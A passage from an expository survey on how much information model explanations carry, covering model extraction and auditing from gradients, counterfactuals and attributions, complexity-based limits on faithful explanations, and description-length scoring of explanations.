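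The outputs in these results are exact numerical values, but many services return only a class. A yes-or-no decision carries at most one bit, so a learner that wants dh parameters to a precision of b bits each would need at least about dhb decisions. Gradients reduce the number of queries far more when they replace classes than when they replace numerical outputs, but they don't reduce the number of bits the learner needs.

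The 2018 experiments show the same pattern. Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target model's gradients as well as its outputs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy at classifying digits (not at simulating the network) after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries. Each image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients hold 7,840 numbers even if each gradient covers only one of the network's ten outputs. A thousand labels that each name one of ten digits hold at most 3,322 bits. The gradients would hold fewer bits than that only if each number took less than half a bit. If each label query instead returned ten probabilities, nine of them free to vary, the labels would hold 9,000 numbers, and the two methods would use about the same amount of data.

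Even the saving in queries shrank as the models became more complex, from about 1,000-fold for a one-layer network to 100-fold for the small convolutional network and 10-fold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image classifiers. Those two classified small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, so a gradient of 3,072 numbers replaced about ten labels. Gradients helped very little when the copy was a ResNet-18 and the target model was a VGG11.

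So the remaining advantage is needing fewer queries, which matters a great deal if the service charges for each request or limits how many a customer can make.

### What later attempts found

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, 13 of them on extraction. They argue that attackers with explanations should be compared with the same attackers without them, keeping everything else unchanged, which amounts to measuring simulation gain. Many of the studies also changed the query strategy or the copy's design when they added explanations, so their results don't isolate what the explanations contributed.

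One of the survey's cleaner comparisons involves MEGEX, a method for a learner that has no data and must generate its own inputs. On the same kind of photographs, its copy reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million gradient queries, while the version without gradients needed 20 million queries. Another method trained the copy to reproduce heat maps as well as outputs, which raised accuracy by 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on the photographs.

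The survey also describes Autolycus, which uses LIME and SHAP explanations to choose the next query. It copied several simple models of tabular data with few queries, but explanations of individual pixels were too uninformative for it to copy image classifiers. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of this method separately. Autolycus uses the explanation's ranking of features to choose which one to change, but across six datasets the ranking gave no systematic advantage over choosing at random. LIME also supplies cut points that suggest new values for a feature, and these raised simulation accuracy by up to 41 percentage points. By default, though, LIME's cut points are the quartiles of the explainer's background data. They depend on the applicants and not on the model, so a learner with its own sample of applicants can calculate nearly the same ones.

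Magara and colleagues then built an attack that uses no explanations. On models with continuous features, it scored 7 points higher than Autolycus with cut points included. They tested only default LIME and SHAP on tabular data, and they gave the learner the type of model it was copying.

### Rebuilding from counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have received a different output, such as the same loan application with a higher income. For a linear classifier, the closest such input in straight-line distance lies on the boundary, and the direction to it from the original input is perpendicular to the boundary. That point and direction determine every decision the classifier makes, so one query is enough to rebuild it.

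Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, add that banks usually explain only refusals, so the learner must query a refused applicant to get an explanation. If the bank refuses a share v of the input space, n random queries include at least one refused applicant with probability 1 − (1 − v)ⁿ. When v is 10%, 29 queries give a 95% chance.

The number of queries needed to rebuild a model also depends on what "closest" means. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a small number of targeted queries recovers a linear model's exact parameters. According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), one counterfactual is enough with straight-line distance, but a model with p features takes p + 1 of them if distance means the sum of the changes or the largest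 change. With the sum, the shortest way across the boundary is to change only the feature with the most weight, which is convenient for an applicant but reveals little about the other features.

When the boundary is curved, each closest counterfactual gives a flat surface that touches it at one point, and the learner pieces these together. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that if the approved region is convex with a smooth boundary, the expected share of wrong predictions after n random queries is O(n^(−2/(d−1))). With three features, doubling the queries halves this bound. With 21 features, halving it takes 1,024 times as many queries. (In their simulations with spherical boundaries, the error fell faster than the bound.)

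For ReLU networks they divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat inside each one. The learner rebuilds the whole boundary with probability at least

1 − k(1 − v*)ⁿ,

where k is the number of cells that the boundary passes through and v* is the smallest share of the input space whose counterfactuals land in any one of them. Since v* can't be more than 1/k, the guarantee says nothing until n reaches about k ln k, and k can grow exponentially with the number of features.

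Practical results look better than these bounds. With 400 queries to small neural networks on four tabular datasets, Dissanayake and Dutta built copies that reached a simulation accuracy of 94% to 99%. An older method that used counterfactuals less effectively reached 89% to 92%. Because both methods used counterfactuals, the comparison doesn't measure how much a learner gains over having labels alone. Oksuz and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Aïvodji and colleagues that could beat a method with eight times as many labels.

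A learner can also reconstruct decision trees exactly from counterfactuals. The method, by Khouna and colleagues, requires a service that returns the closest counterfactual within any box the learner specifies. Magara and colleagues point out that real services rarely offer this.

### Auditing a single feature

An auditor may need to know only one property of a model. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) count the queries it takes to find out whether a model is sensitive to one feature, such as an applicant's sex. A model is sensitive to a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature can get different outputs. Without explanations, an auditor who tests random pairs of such inputs needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting a feature that changes the output in 1% of them. For a linear classifier with closest counterfactuals, the auditor needs one query, because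 the counterfactual changes every feature with nonzero weight.

Other explanations come with much weaker guarantees. An "anchor" is a box of inputs around the original that all get the same output. An applicant who scores 700 might hear that everyone from 700 to 1,000 gets approved, which is true but gives no more information about the cut-off than the approval did. With anchors this unhelpful, the auditor needs on the order of d log(1/ε) queries in the worst case, where ε is the share of responsive pairs it must not miss. That is about as many as it would need to learn the classifier without explanations. Typical anchors were more useful, and on one dataset they cut the queries needed to estimate the weights by more than half.

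For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of tests that led to the output. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, because the auditor has to see the whole tree to be sure that it doesn't use a feature. Finding a feature that the tree does use was much quicker. In a 1,030-node tree that predicts credit default, the auditor took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

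### When an attribution is no better than a guess

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common ways to score features, fare much worse in theory than plain gradients. Both compare the input with a baseline, such as the training data or an all-black image, and both have two properties:

- They are complete, meaning that the features' scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
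- They are linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024) that these properties can make a score useless for predicting what happens when the feature changes. Suppose a learner uses the score to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as the feature increases. Whatever rule the learner uses, its guaranteed accuracy on models whose output rises and its guaranteed accuracy on models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin already achieves.

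To see why, suppose two models output a probability of loan approval, and the baseline is an applicant who scores 300. Both models give that applicant 0.2 and an applicant who scores 600 a probability of 0.5. One model keeps rising beyond 600, while the other peaks at 550 and is falling at 600. Completeness requires the score's attribution to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for both models, so the applicant at 600 can't tell from it whether a higher score would help. Adding features that neither model uses doesn't change the score's attribution, because linearity gives those features zero.

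The theorem assumes that the baseline reaches outside the neighbourhood the learner is asking about, and that the model class can combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. The proof concerns the worst case, but when Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, though not on images.

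All of this is consistent with the reconstruction theorem. A plain gradient isn't complete, so the impossibility result of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't cover it. The gradient depends only on how the model behaves at the input itself, and they prove that it reveals whether the output responds to small enough changes. Their impossibility result is also about one attribution at one input, while the learner of Milli and colleagues combines many. In the loan example, a second attribution at 601 would be slightly above or below 0.3, which would be enough to tell the two possibilities apart.

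The theorems also differ in the model class they assume. A single SHAP explanation is enough to rebuild a linear model, because each feature's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline average. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider much broader classes in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the learner still considers plausible. By this standard, gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP and anchors are uninformative if it could be any decision tree.

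Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model on changed inputs instead. In their example, a learner wants to know whether changing ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can't change faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time and never report one that doesn't exist. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

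### Checking an explainer that nobody trusts

The results so far assume that the explanations are true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) drops that assumption. An auditor sees a random sample of inputs with the model's outputs and explanations, as a group of loan applicants might if they pooled their letters from the bank. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that supposedly matches the model there. This covers anchors and, loosely, gradients and LIME, but not SHAP, which has no such region. The auditor wants to estimate how often a rule disagrees with the model on more than a set share of its region.

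To test a rule, the auditor needs other applicants who fall inside its region. If the smallest region contains a share λ of all applicants, the auditor needs a sample that grows almost in proportion to 1/λ, and a sample of about that order is also enough. Regions can be tiny when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres and the middle sphere has the opposite class. Around any point on the outer sphere, a linear rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one point in a billion.

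This bound doesn't apply to Milli's learner, because it takes the gradients as correct and chooses its inputs. Choosing inputs also helps an auditor, which can then sample directly inside a region, but checking may still take more effort than the explanations are worth. Yadav and colleagues give a bound under which confirming an anchor's claimed accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 740 samples. Random testing without explanations needs only 59 pairs for a 95% chance of detecting a feature that matters in 5% of pairs.

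Checking a gradient takes far fewer queries if the service returns exact numerical outputs. The learner takes a tiny step in a random direction and compares the change in output with the change that the gradient predicts. A false gradient will almost never pass this test, so two outputs are enough to check all d numbers, though at that one point only. The test only checks that the service's answers are consistent with each other, so if the bank answers every query from a model that it doesn't use for real applicants, no number of queries will reveal it.

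## Theorems on how short a faithful explanation can be

Proving by examples that the bank makes no exceptions takes an example for each of the 1,000 scores, but a learner who trusts the bank needs only the words "620, no exceptions". A simple counting argument limits how short any message can be, whether or not it consists of examples.

A message of k bits can take 2ᵏ values. If a given learner turns each message into one decision function, k bits can single out at most 2ᵏ target models. (Allowing shorter messages as well less than doubles this limit.) The limit holds whether the bits encode a heat map, a rule, a set of examples or a paragraph of English. A paragraph of 500 characters holds 3,500 bits in ASCII, which uses seven bits per character. A model with twelve yes-or-no features has 2¹² = 4,096 possible inputs, so there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible models that answer yes or no to each input.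 Whatever code the explainer and learner agree on, most of these models will have no 500-character paragraph that singles them out.

For the bank that may make one exception, about 20 bits are enough, ten for the cut-off and ten for the exception. A labelled example holds about 11 bits, so counting alone would allow a lesson of two examples. The plain learner may need 998 more because of how it learns from examples, rather than because of the number of bits needed to describe the model.

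A learner that rules nothing out must consider all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions on the 1,000 scores. Listing the 1,000 outcomes in order takes 1,000 bits. Fewer than one function in 1,000 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than that list, because there are too few shorter messages to give each function its own.

### The shortest program for a model

Counting arguments limit how short explanations can be across a whole class of models. Measuring the shortest explanation of one particular model requires an agreed language, and theorists use a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on every input. The line "return score >= 620" has 19 characters, or 133 bits in ASCII, whereas the learner that already knew there was a cut-off needed only ten bits.

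K(f) depends on the language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in any other, given a translator, so switching languages changes K(f) by at most the translator's length, whatever f is. A translator of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a model that takes a billion bits to describe, but it matters a great deal for short explanations, since someone could design a language in which the letter "A" means the bank's model.

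No program can compute K(f) in general. Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* that a program can approach it from above but not from below. Finding a short program for a model shows that K(f) is at most that program's length, but failing to find one is very little evidence that none exists.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to limit how accurate an explanation of a given length can be. Rao treats an explanation as a function g that stands in for the target model f, takes K(g) as its length, and defines ε_f(k) as the smallest error of any explanation with K(g) ≤ k. If error means the share of test inputs on which g and f differ, then 1 − ε_f(k) is the highest simulation accuracy a learner can achieve by running an explanation of at most k bits. This minimum error never rises as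 k grows, and it reaches zero by k = K(f), because the explanation can then be the model's own shortest program.

Rao's complexity gap theorem states that any explanation sufficiently shorter than K(f), the length of the shortest program for the model f, disagrees with the model on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would itself be a program for f shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

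A shorter explanation may get only one input wrong, though. Suppose a bank has a trillion possible applicant records and makes a million exceptions to its cut-off at random. Listing the exceptions takes about 21 million bits, but an explanation that gives only the cut-off still predicts 99.9999% of decisions correctly. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how often an explanation will be wrong from how much shorter it is than the model.

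Rao extends the result to average error over any set of test inputs, but the extension holds only if every input has some chance of appearing in the test. If the bank's only exception is at 300 and no test applicant scores 300, the plain cut-off is a shorter explanation with no error on the test.

"Shorter than the model" also means shorter than the model's shortest program, which may be far shorter than its file of weights. A network with seven billion weights might compute only the cut-off at 620, and then "return score >= 620" explains it completely. Even if a network does something complicated, its training code, training data and random seed make a program that rebuilds it, so K(f) can't be larger than their combined length. The number of weights gives an upper limit on K(f), but Rao later uses it as a lower limit too, without an argument for doing so.

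These points weaken Rao's conclusion that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The theorem supports that conclusion only if a single wrong prediction anywhere is more than negligible error, as it might be for an auditor looking for a secret exception.

### How much error a random function forces

Rao derives a limit on average error from random functions. With n yes-or-no features there are N = 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a coin toss decides the output for each one. Rao claims that for nearly every such function, all explanations up to almost N bits long are wrong on at least 25% of inputs. If so, a learner would need nearly the full table of outputs to predict more than three-quarters of them.

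A simple explanation does better. It lists the outputs for the first 60% of inputs, then gives the more common output among the rest, which takes about 0.6N bits. It is right on every listed input and at least half of the others, so its simulation accuracy is at least 80% for any function.

The mistake is in the last step of Rao's proof. For one fixed explanation, the chance that a random function agrees with it on at least three-quarters of inputs is at most e^(−N/8), which is about 2^(−0.18N). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of up to k bits, so the chance that any of them does so well is less than

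2^(k + 1 − 0.18N).

This bound on the probability is tiny when k is far enough below 0.18N. When k is close to N, the bound is about 2^(0.82N), which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Rao states that the shrinking factor outweighs the growing one, but the opposite is true when k is close to N.

Rate-distortion theory, the study of how many bits an approximate copy needs, gives the correct threshold. It uses the entropy function H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)), and H(1/4) is about 0.811. At most 2^(0.811N) functions differ from a given explanation on at most a quarter of inputs. There are fewer than 2^(k + 1) explanations of up to k bits, so at most 2^(k + 1 + 0.811N) of the 2^N functions are that close to any of them. This is a vanishing share unless k is nearly (1 − 0.811)N = 0.189N or more.

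Explanations of about that length are also enough. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that one can choose roughly 2^(0.189N) functions, multiplied by a factor that grows only as a power of N, so that every function on N inputs differs from at least one of them on at most a quarter of the inputs. The explainer names the nearest one, which takes 0.189N bits plus a term of order log N. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 inputs, and the threshold is about 198,000 bits, whereas Rao's claim would put it above a million.

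The same argument works for other accuracies. The table gives lengths as a share of N bits and leaves out small terms.

| Simulation accuracy | Listing some outputs and guessing the rest | Shortest possible for a random function |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 75% | 50% | 18.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 53.1% |
| 99% | 98% | 91.9% |

So even a function without any pattern can be partly explained, and the first bits of the explanation raise accuracy the most. An explanation 3% as long as the full table can raise accuracy from 50% to 60%.

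Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that for other functions, the curve relating error to explanation length can take almost any shape within the limits set by the counting argument. In one of their examples, the lowest possible error falls to 1/3 as the explanation approaches 0.082N bits, then drops to 1/6 with slightly more length. A learner would predict about 67% of outputs correctly with an explanation just below that threshold and 83% with one just above it.

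That example conflicts with Rao's suggestion that small changes in length bring small changes in error, with diminishing returns as explanations get longer. Rao proves diminishing returns only beyond some unspecified length. Since the error is zero at lengths of K(f) or more, the theorem is true of any model with a finite program and does not constrain the error of explanations shorter than K(f).

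### Smooth models with many features

Most models people want to explain usually give similar outputs for similar inputs. A model is L-Lipschitz if its outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Suppose such a model has d features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the explanation must predict the model's output to within δ for every input.

One way to explain such a model is to divide the input space into a grid of small cells and give one output for each. Rao shows that this takes on the order of (L/δ)^d log(L/δ) bits when d, the number of features, is fixed. The number of bits grows very quickly with d.

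Rao also gives a lower bound, meant to show that no other method can avoid this growth. For every L-Lipschitz model, it claims, an explanation of k bits must have a worst-case error of at least about L · 2^(−k/d). A model that always outputs 0.5 is a counterexample, since it is L-Lipschitz and has a very short, perfect explanation. The proof wrongly assumes that the output varies as much as the Lipschitz condition allows.

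Even for a difficult model, the bound is far too low to support the point. Solving it for k gives about d log₂(L/δ) bits. With L = 1, d = 10 features and δ = 0.02, that is about 56 bits, ignoring constants, which is roughly enough to specify a single input to that precision. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) proves that specifying a Lipschitz function takes exponentially more bits than specifying a point in its domain.

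The tool for this is metric entropy, the number of bits needed to specify any member of a set to a given accuracy. *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, 1959) introduced it. We can see why it is so large here by dividing each feature's range into m equal parts, which makes m^d cells. The model can output zero everywhere except for an optional bump in the middle of each cell, and a bump can be L/(2m) high without breaking the Lipschitz condition. There are 2^(m^d) ways to choose which cells have bumps, and any two choices differ by L/(2m) at the centre of some cell. If that difference is more than 2δ, no explanation can be within δ of both, so each choice needs its own explanation.

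With L = 1 and δ = 0.02, m can be 12. Explaining the hardest models then takes 12 bits with one feature, 1,728 with three, and about 62 billion with ten. *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions* (2026) confirms that the requirement grows as (L/δ)^d. Its upper bound is of the same order because it uses a constant number of bits per grid cell for a given d, but the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart.

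So Rao is right that the hardest smooth models need explanations that grow exponentially with the number of features, even though the lower bound doesn't establish it. But a given trained network may not be close to the hardest case, and real data may occupy only a small part of the input space. If records with 1,000 features all lie on a ten-dimensional surface, Rao's grid method needs an exponent of 10 instead of 1,000.

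An explanation can also be shorter if it covers the model only near one input. Rao claims that explaining the model within a distance r takes only about log(Lr/δ) bits. That is true when r is at most δ/L, because the output then barely changes and one number covers the whole neighbourhood. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's program looks up the right output for each small region, but the proof omits the bits needed to store those outputs. The bump argument also applies inside the neighbourhood, and it shows that the required number of bits grows as (Lr/δ)^d. Local explanations are still much shorter than global ones. With ten features, halving the radius cuts the requirement for the hardest models by a factor of about 1,000.

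### Surprise plus explanation

Language models choose their outputs partly at random, so a complete explanation has to convey probabilities. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove a limit for such models in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to calculate the model's output probabilities to any desired precision.

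Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to output y on input x. The surprise of y is −log₂ Q(y | x), so an output with probability 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. Let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x. If e is a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x, and |e| is its length in bits, then

surprise of y + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c,

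where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output.

The proof turns the explanation into part of a program for y. The interpreter calculates the output probabilities from e. A standard code then assigns shorter code words to more likely outputs, so the code word for y is at most about four bits longer than y's surprise. The explanation and the code word together are enough to print y, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that prints y. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

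Suppose a model answers a question in 1,000 characters, or 7,000 bits. Suppose also that the shortest program that prints the answer, given the question, is 3,000 bits long, and that the model gave the answer a probability of 2^(−1,000). The surprise is 1,000 bits, which leaves 2,000 bits for the explanation and the logarithmic term. Ignoring c, the explanation must be at least about 1,980 bits long, or 283 characters.

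Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions can't all hold. The task is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is short enough for people to understand, and it is completely faithful. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness in most applications. (Where a simpler surrogate model would do the job, they suggest giving up some performance instead.)

But 283 characters is only a few sentences, and the inequality can never require much more than the length of the answer. Under Vereshchagin and Vitányi's definitions, a program can always print y by quoting it, so C(y | x) is at most the length of y plus a constant. That limit is one bit plus a constant for a classifier that approves or refuses, and ten bits plus a constant for one with 1,000 classes. A completely faithful explanation of what the bank's model does with one applicant could just be "refused, with certainty", which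 satisfies the theorem but is pure leakage.

The constant c weakens the inequality further. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, c includes a term equal to minus three times the length of the interpreter. If the explanation is in English, the interpreter has to be a program that can interpret English. A language model with seven billion eight-bit weights takes up 56 billion bits, so using one as the interpreter could loosen the bound by up to 168 billion bits. An interpreter for a formal language could be far shorter, but then people would have to read explanations in that language.

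### Asking many questions at once

A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on every input. Suzuki and Wang note that it can't be shorter than the explanation for any single input, up to a constant, so their limit applies to it as well. The resulting limit is only the largest of the single-input limits, which are all trivial for a classifier.

The same theorem gives a stronger limit if a whole batch of questions is treated as one input. Someone with a global explanation can find the probability of any list of answers by multiplying the probabilities of the individual answers. The length of the explanation plus the total surprise must then be at least the complexity of the whole list given the questions, up to the same kinds of small terms.

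For the bank with one exception, the batch can be all 1,000 scores. Given the scores, the list of decisions takes about 20 bits to describe. If the model is certain of every decision, the surprise is zero and the explanation needs about 20 bits, which agrees with the counting argument. This holds even if the decisions are wrong, because the outputs of a model with no randomness have zero surprise under that model. The result therefore doesn't depend on how well the model performs, and it is close to Rao's complexity gap theorem.

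A little randomness in the model can undo the improvement. If the model gives each of these decisions a probability of 99%, the surprise is 0.0145 bits per decision, or 14.5 bits for the batch. The inequality then requires an explanation of only about five bits, even though picking this model out of a million similar ones still takes 20 bits. A batch needs enough questions to reveal the model's complexity, but each question adds surprise.

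The method works best when a model has learned many facts that no rule would predict. Suppose a language model can recite a million random ten-digit telephone numbers with near certainty when given the names. Each number takes about 33 bits, so a complete explanation needs at least 33 million bits, less the small terms. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, a person who reads 238 words a minute without stopping takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading 33 million bits would take about three days. Remembering them would be much harder, since the record for reciting digits of pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

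Without such facts, it is hard to show that a complete explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang explain why average unpredictability doesn't help show this. The average surprise is always at least the entropy of the correct outputs, so an inequality with entropy on the right-hand side would hold even with no explanation. Complexity does matter in their example of a task whose answer is always the same long random string. The answer's entropy is zero, but its complexity can be as large as we like, and the explanation has to contain the string.

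Between these extremes, the same coding argument shows that the average complexity of the correct outputs exceeds their entropy by at most slightly more than the length of a program for the correct probabilities. The theorem can therefore require a long explanation only if the task itself takes many bits to describe. Suzuki and Wang think language is such a task, since computers wrote poor text until very large models arrived, but they call this a hypothesis and acknowledge that no numerical calculation can confirm it. They also calculate that a small language model's weights take up 56 billion bits, more than anyone could read in a year. The weight file is therefore too long to be a readable explanation, but a shorter complete explanation might still exist.

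### Partial explanations, knowledgeable learners and slow programs

Suzuki and Wang prove their theorem only for explanations that leave nothing out, and leave partial ones to future work. For models that give fixed yes-or-no answers, Vereshchagin and Vitányi's curves already cover much of the partial case. In one experiment they describe, researchers added noise to a picture of a cross and used a compression program to look for the best description of each length. Reproducing the noisy picture exactly took about 3,100 bits. At about 250 bits, the best description was the original clean cross with three wrong pixels, and longer descriptions began to copy the noise. If a target model is mostly a simple rule with scattered exceptions, a short explanation may likewise teach the learner the rule with very little loss of accuracy.

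A partial explanation can also answer a single question. Answering "Does the bank make any exceptions?" takes one bit, however complicated the exceptions are, but the answer may barely improve simulation accuracy.

The limits on length also depend on what the learner already knows. K(f) assumes no knowledge beyond the programming language. For a learner with relevant knowledge, the right quantity is the length of the shortest program that computes f with that knowledge as an extra input. De Rooij and Vitányi's *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* extends the theory of approximate descriptions to include such "side information". For example, someone who understands last year's loan model needs to be told only what has changed. If the learner has the right telephone directory, the explanation could give the directory's title instead of the 33 million bits.

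The counting argument still holds when the learner has prior knowledge, because k bits can single out at most 2ᵏ models for any one learner. Prior knowledge only changes which models have short messages. Practical scores based on description length also have to account for what the learner already knows.

A short explanation can take a lot of effort to use, which is a problem for Rao's interpretation of K(f) as the least mental effort needed to understand a function. For example, a pseudo-random number generator can turn a secret 128-bit number into a million yes-or-no outputs that look like coin tosses. Its code and the secret number make a complete explanation that might fit on a page. A learner with a computer could use it to predict every output, but a person with only a pencil would probably do no better than guessing, because working out even one output could take thousands of steps.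 Similarly, a short program can search through every possibility to find the well-spread functions that Vereshchagin and Vitányi use, but with 20 features no computer could finish the search.

Suzuki and Wang list running time among the things their theorem leaves out. They point out that language models and image generators use the same weights many times, so they do even more calculation than the number of weights would suggest. An explanation could be as short as the theorems allow and still be impossible to follow in practice.

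A longer explanation can also be easier to use. Suzuki and Wang argue that any long but regular explanation has a short equivalent. Their example is "01" repeated a million times, which one line of code can replace. This shows how short the explanation could be, but a person learning a difficult rule may do better with the rule, three worked cases and a warning about a common mistake, even though the cases and the warning follow from the rule.

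## Scoring explanations in bits

Counting arguments show how short an explanation could be, but they don't score one that somebody has actually written. To do that, researchers need to weigh its length against the outputs it fails to predict. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, measures both in bits. It favours the explanation with the smallest total of

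bits for the explanation + bits for what it leaves unexplained.

This is a two-part code. Suppose a bank follows the cut-off at 620 for all but 20 of its 1,000 scores. Fifteen of the exceptions are the scores from 590 to 604, which the bank approves, and the other five are scattered. Naming one score takes about 10 bits.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
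| None | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The cut-off | 10 | 200 | 210 |
| The cut-off and the band from 590 to 604 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| The same, plus a second band for one scattered exception | 50 | 40 | 90 |

Describing the second band takes 20 bits and saves 10, so listing that exception on its own takes fewer bits. If the explanation leads to a probability p for the target model's actual output instead of a firm prediction, encoding that output takes −log₂ p bits, which is its surprise.

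It is hard to agree on a code for the first part. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) gives an extreme case. Sending the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits one by one, with no explanation, takes 199,000 bits. Sending a network that classifies 98.4% of digits correctly takes more than 8.6 million bits at 32 bits per weight, which is over 40 times as many.

### Predicting each output before seeing it

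Prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential") avoids writing down what the learner knows. The learner sees an input and gives a probability to each possible output. It then finds out the target model's output, pays that output's surprise, and learns from the example before moving on to the next. After an explanation E, the total is

L(E) = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(f(xᵢ)),

where pᵢ is the learner's probability after E and the first i − 1 outputs. Blier and Ollivier applied the method to the digit labels, retraining a network at intervals on the labels it had already seen. The total was 4,100 bits, and the network reached 99.5% accuracy. Memorising earns nothing under this code, because the learner pays for each output before it has a chance to memorise it.

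To score an explanation, a researcher compares a learner that has it with one that doesn't:

net saving = L(no explanation) − L(E) − |E|,

where |E| is the explanation's length in bits. Suppose two people predict the plain cut-off bank's decisions on 100 applicants, and only one of them has heard "620", which costs 10 bits. To keep the sums simple, each person gives the correct decision the same probability throughout a block of applicants.

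| Applicants | Probability without "620" | Bits | Probability with "620" | Bits | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 11–30 | 0.70 | 10.3 | 0.95 | 1.5 | 8.8 |
| 31–100 | 0.90 | 10.6 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Total | | 30.9 | | 4.0 | 26.9 |

The net saving is about 17 bits. The bits saved on predictions make up for the length of the explanation by the 14th applicant, so the explanation's score depends on how many predictions the researcher counts. A test on the last applicants alone would show a saving of only 0.14 bits per applicant, and would not show how much faster the second person learned.

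Scoring in bits also weights improvements differently from simulation accuracy. If a learner gives only yes-or-no answers and has accuracy a, recording which answers are wrong takes about H(a) bits per output, where H is the binary entropy function. Raising accuracy from 50% to 59% saves 0.02 bits per output, while raising it from 90% to 99% saves 0.39, even though both are gains of nine percentage points.

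In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separate the bits due to learning from the bits due to errors that remain afterwards. From the total, they subtract the bits the fully trained learner would need for the same outputs, and call the difference the regret. If the two people would finish with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, their regrets are 15.7 and 2.6 bits. About half of the explanation's reduction in bits therefore comes from having less to learn, and half from predicting better at the end. When Yang and colleagues trained networks on two sets of photographs, the regret tracked how much worse the networks did on new images, with correlations above 0.9.

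Suppose an ideal learner knows that the bank uses a plain cut-off, treats all 1,000 cut-offs as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. If the first three applicants score 500, 750 and 600, it gives the correct decisions probabilities of 500/1,000, 250/500 and 150/250. Their product is 150/1,000, the share of cut-offs that are still possible. That share cannot fall below 1/1,000, so the learner's total surprise cannot exceed log₂ 1,000, just under 10 bits, however many applicants it sees. Telling the learner that the cut-off is 620 takes 10 bits and reduces its total surprise by no more than that.

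The same is true on average of any explanation if the learner's beliefs match how often each target model occurs, because a message can't save more bits than it carries. So the average net saving can be positive only if the learner gets less out of examples than it could, or starts with mistaken beliefs. At least one of these is probably true of most people and most neural networks.

Prequential scores can also penalise a learner for a bad start. In one of Blier and Ollivier's tests on photographs, a large network predicted labels better than uniform guessing after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Switching between models as the data grows largely solves this.

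### From datasets to explanations

The with-and-without comparison comes from Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*. They wanted to know what kinds of help make a dataset easier to learn. They call a source of help f useful if it shortens the code for the labels y given the inputs x:

L(y | x, f) < L(y | x).

One of their datasets contains pairs of sentences, and the learner must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. People had marked the decisive words in each pair and written a short reason for the right answer. Both the marks and the reasons shortened the code substantially, but the marks shortened it more. When Perez and colleagues hid all the unmarked words, the code stayed almost as short. When they hid the marked words instead, the code was only slightly shorter than with the pattern of marks alone.

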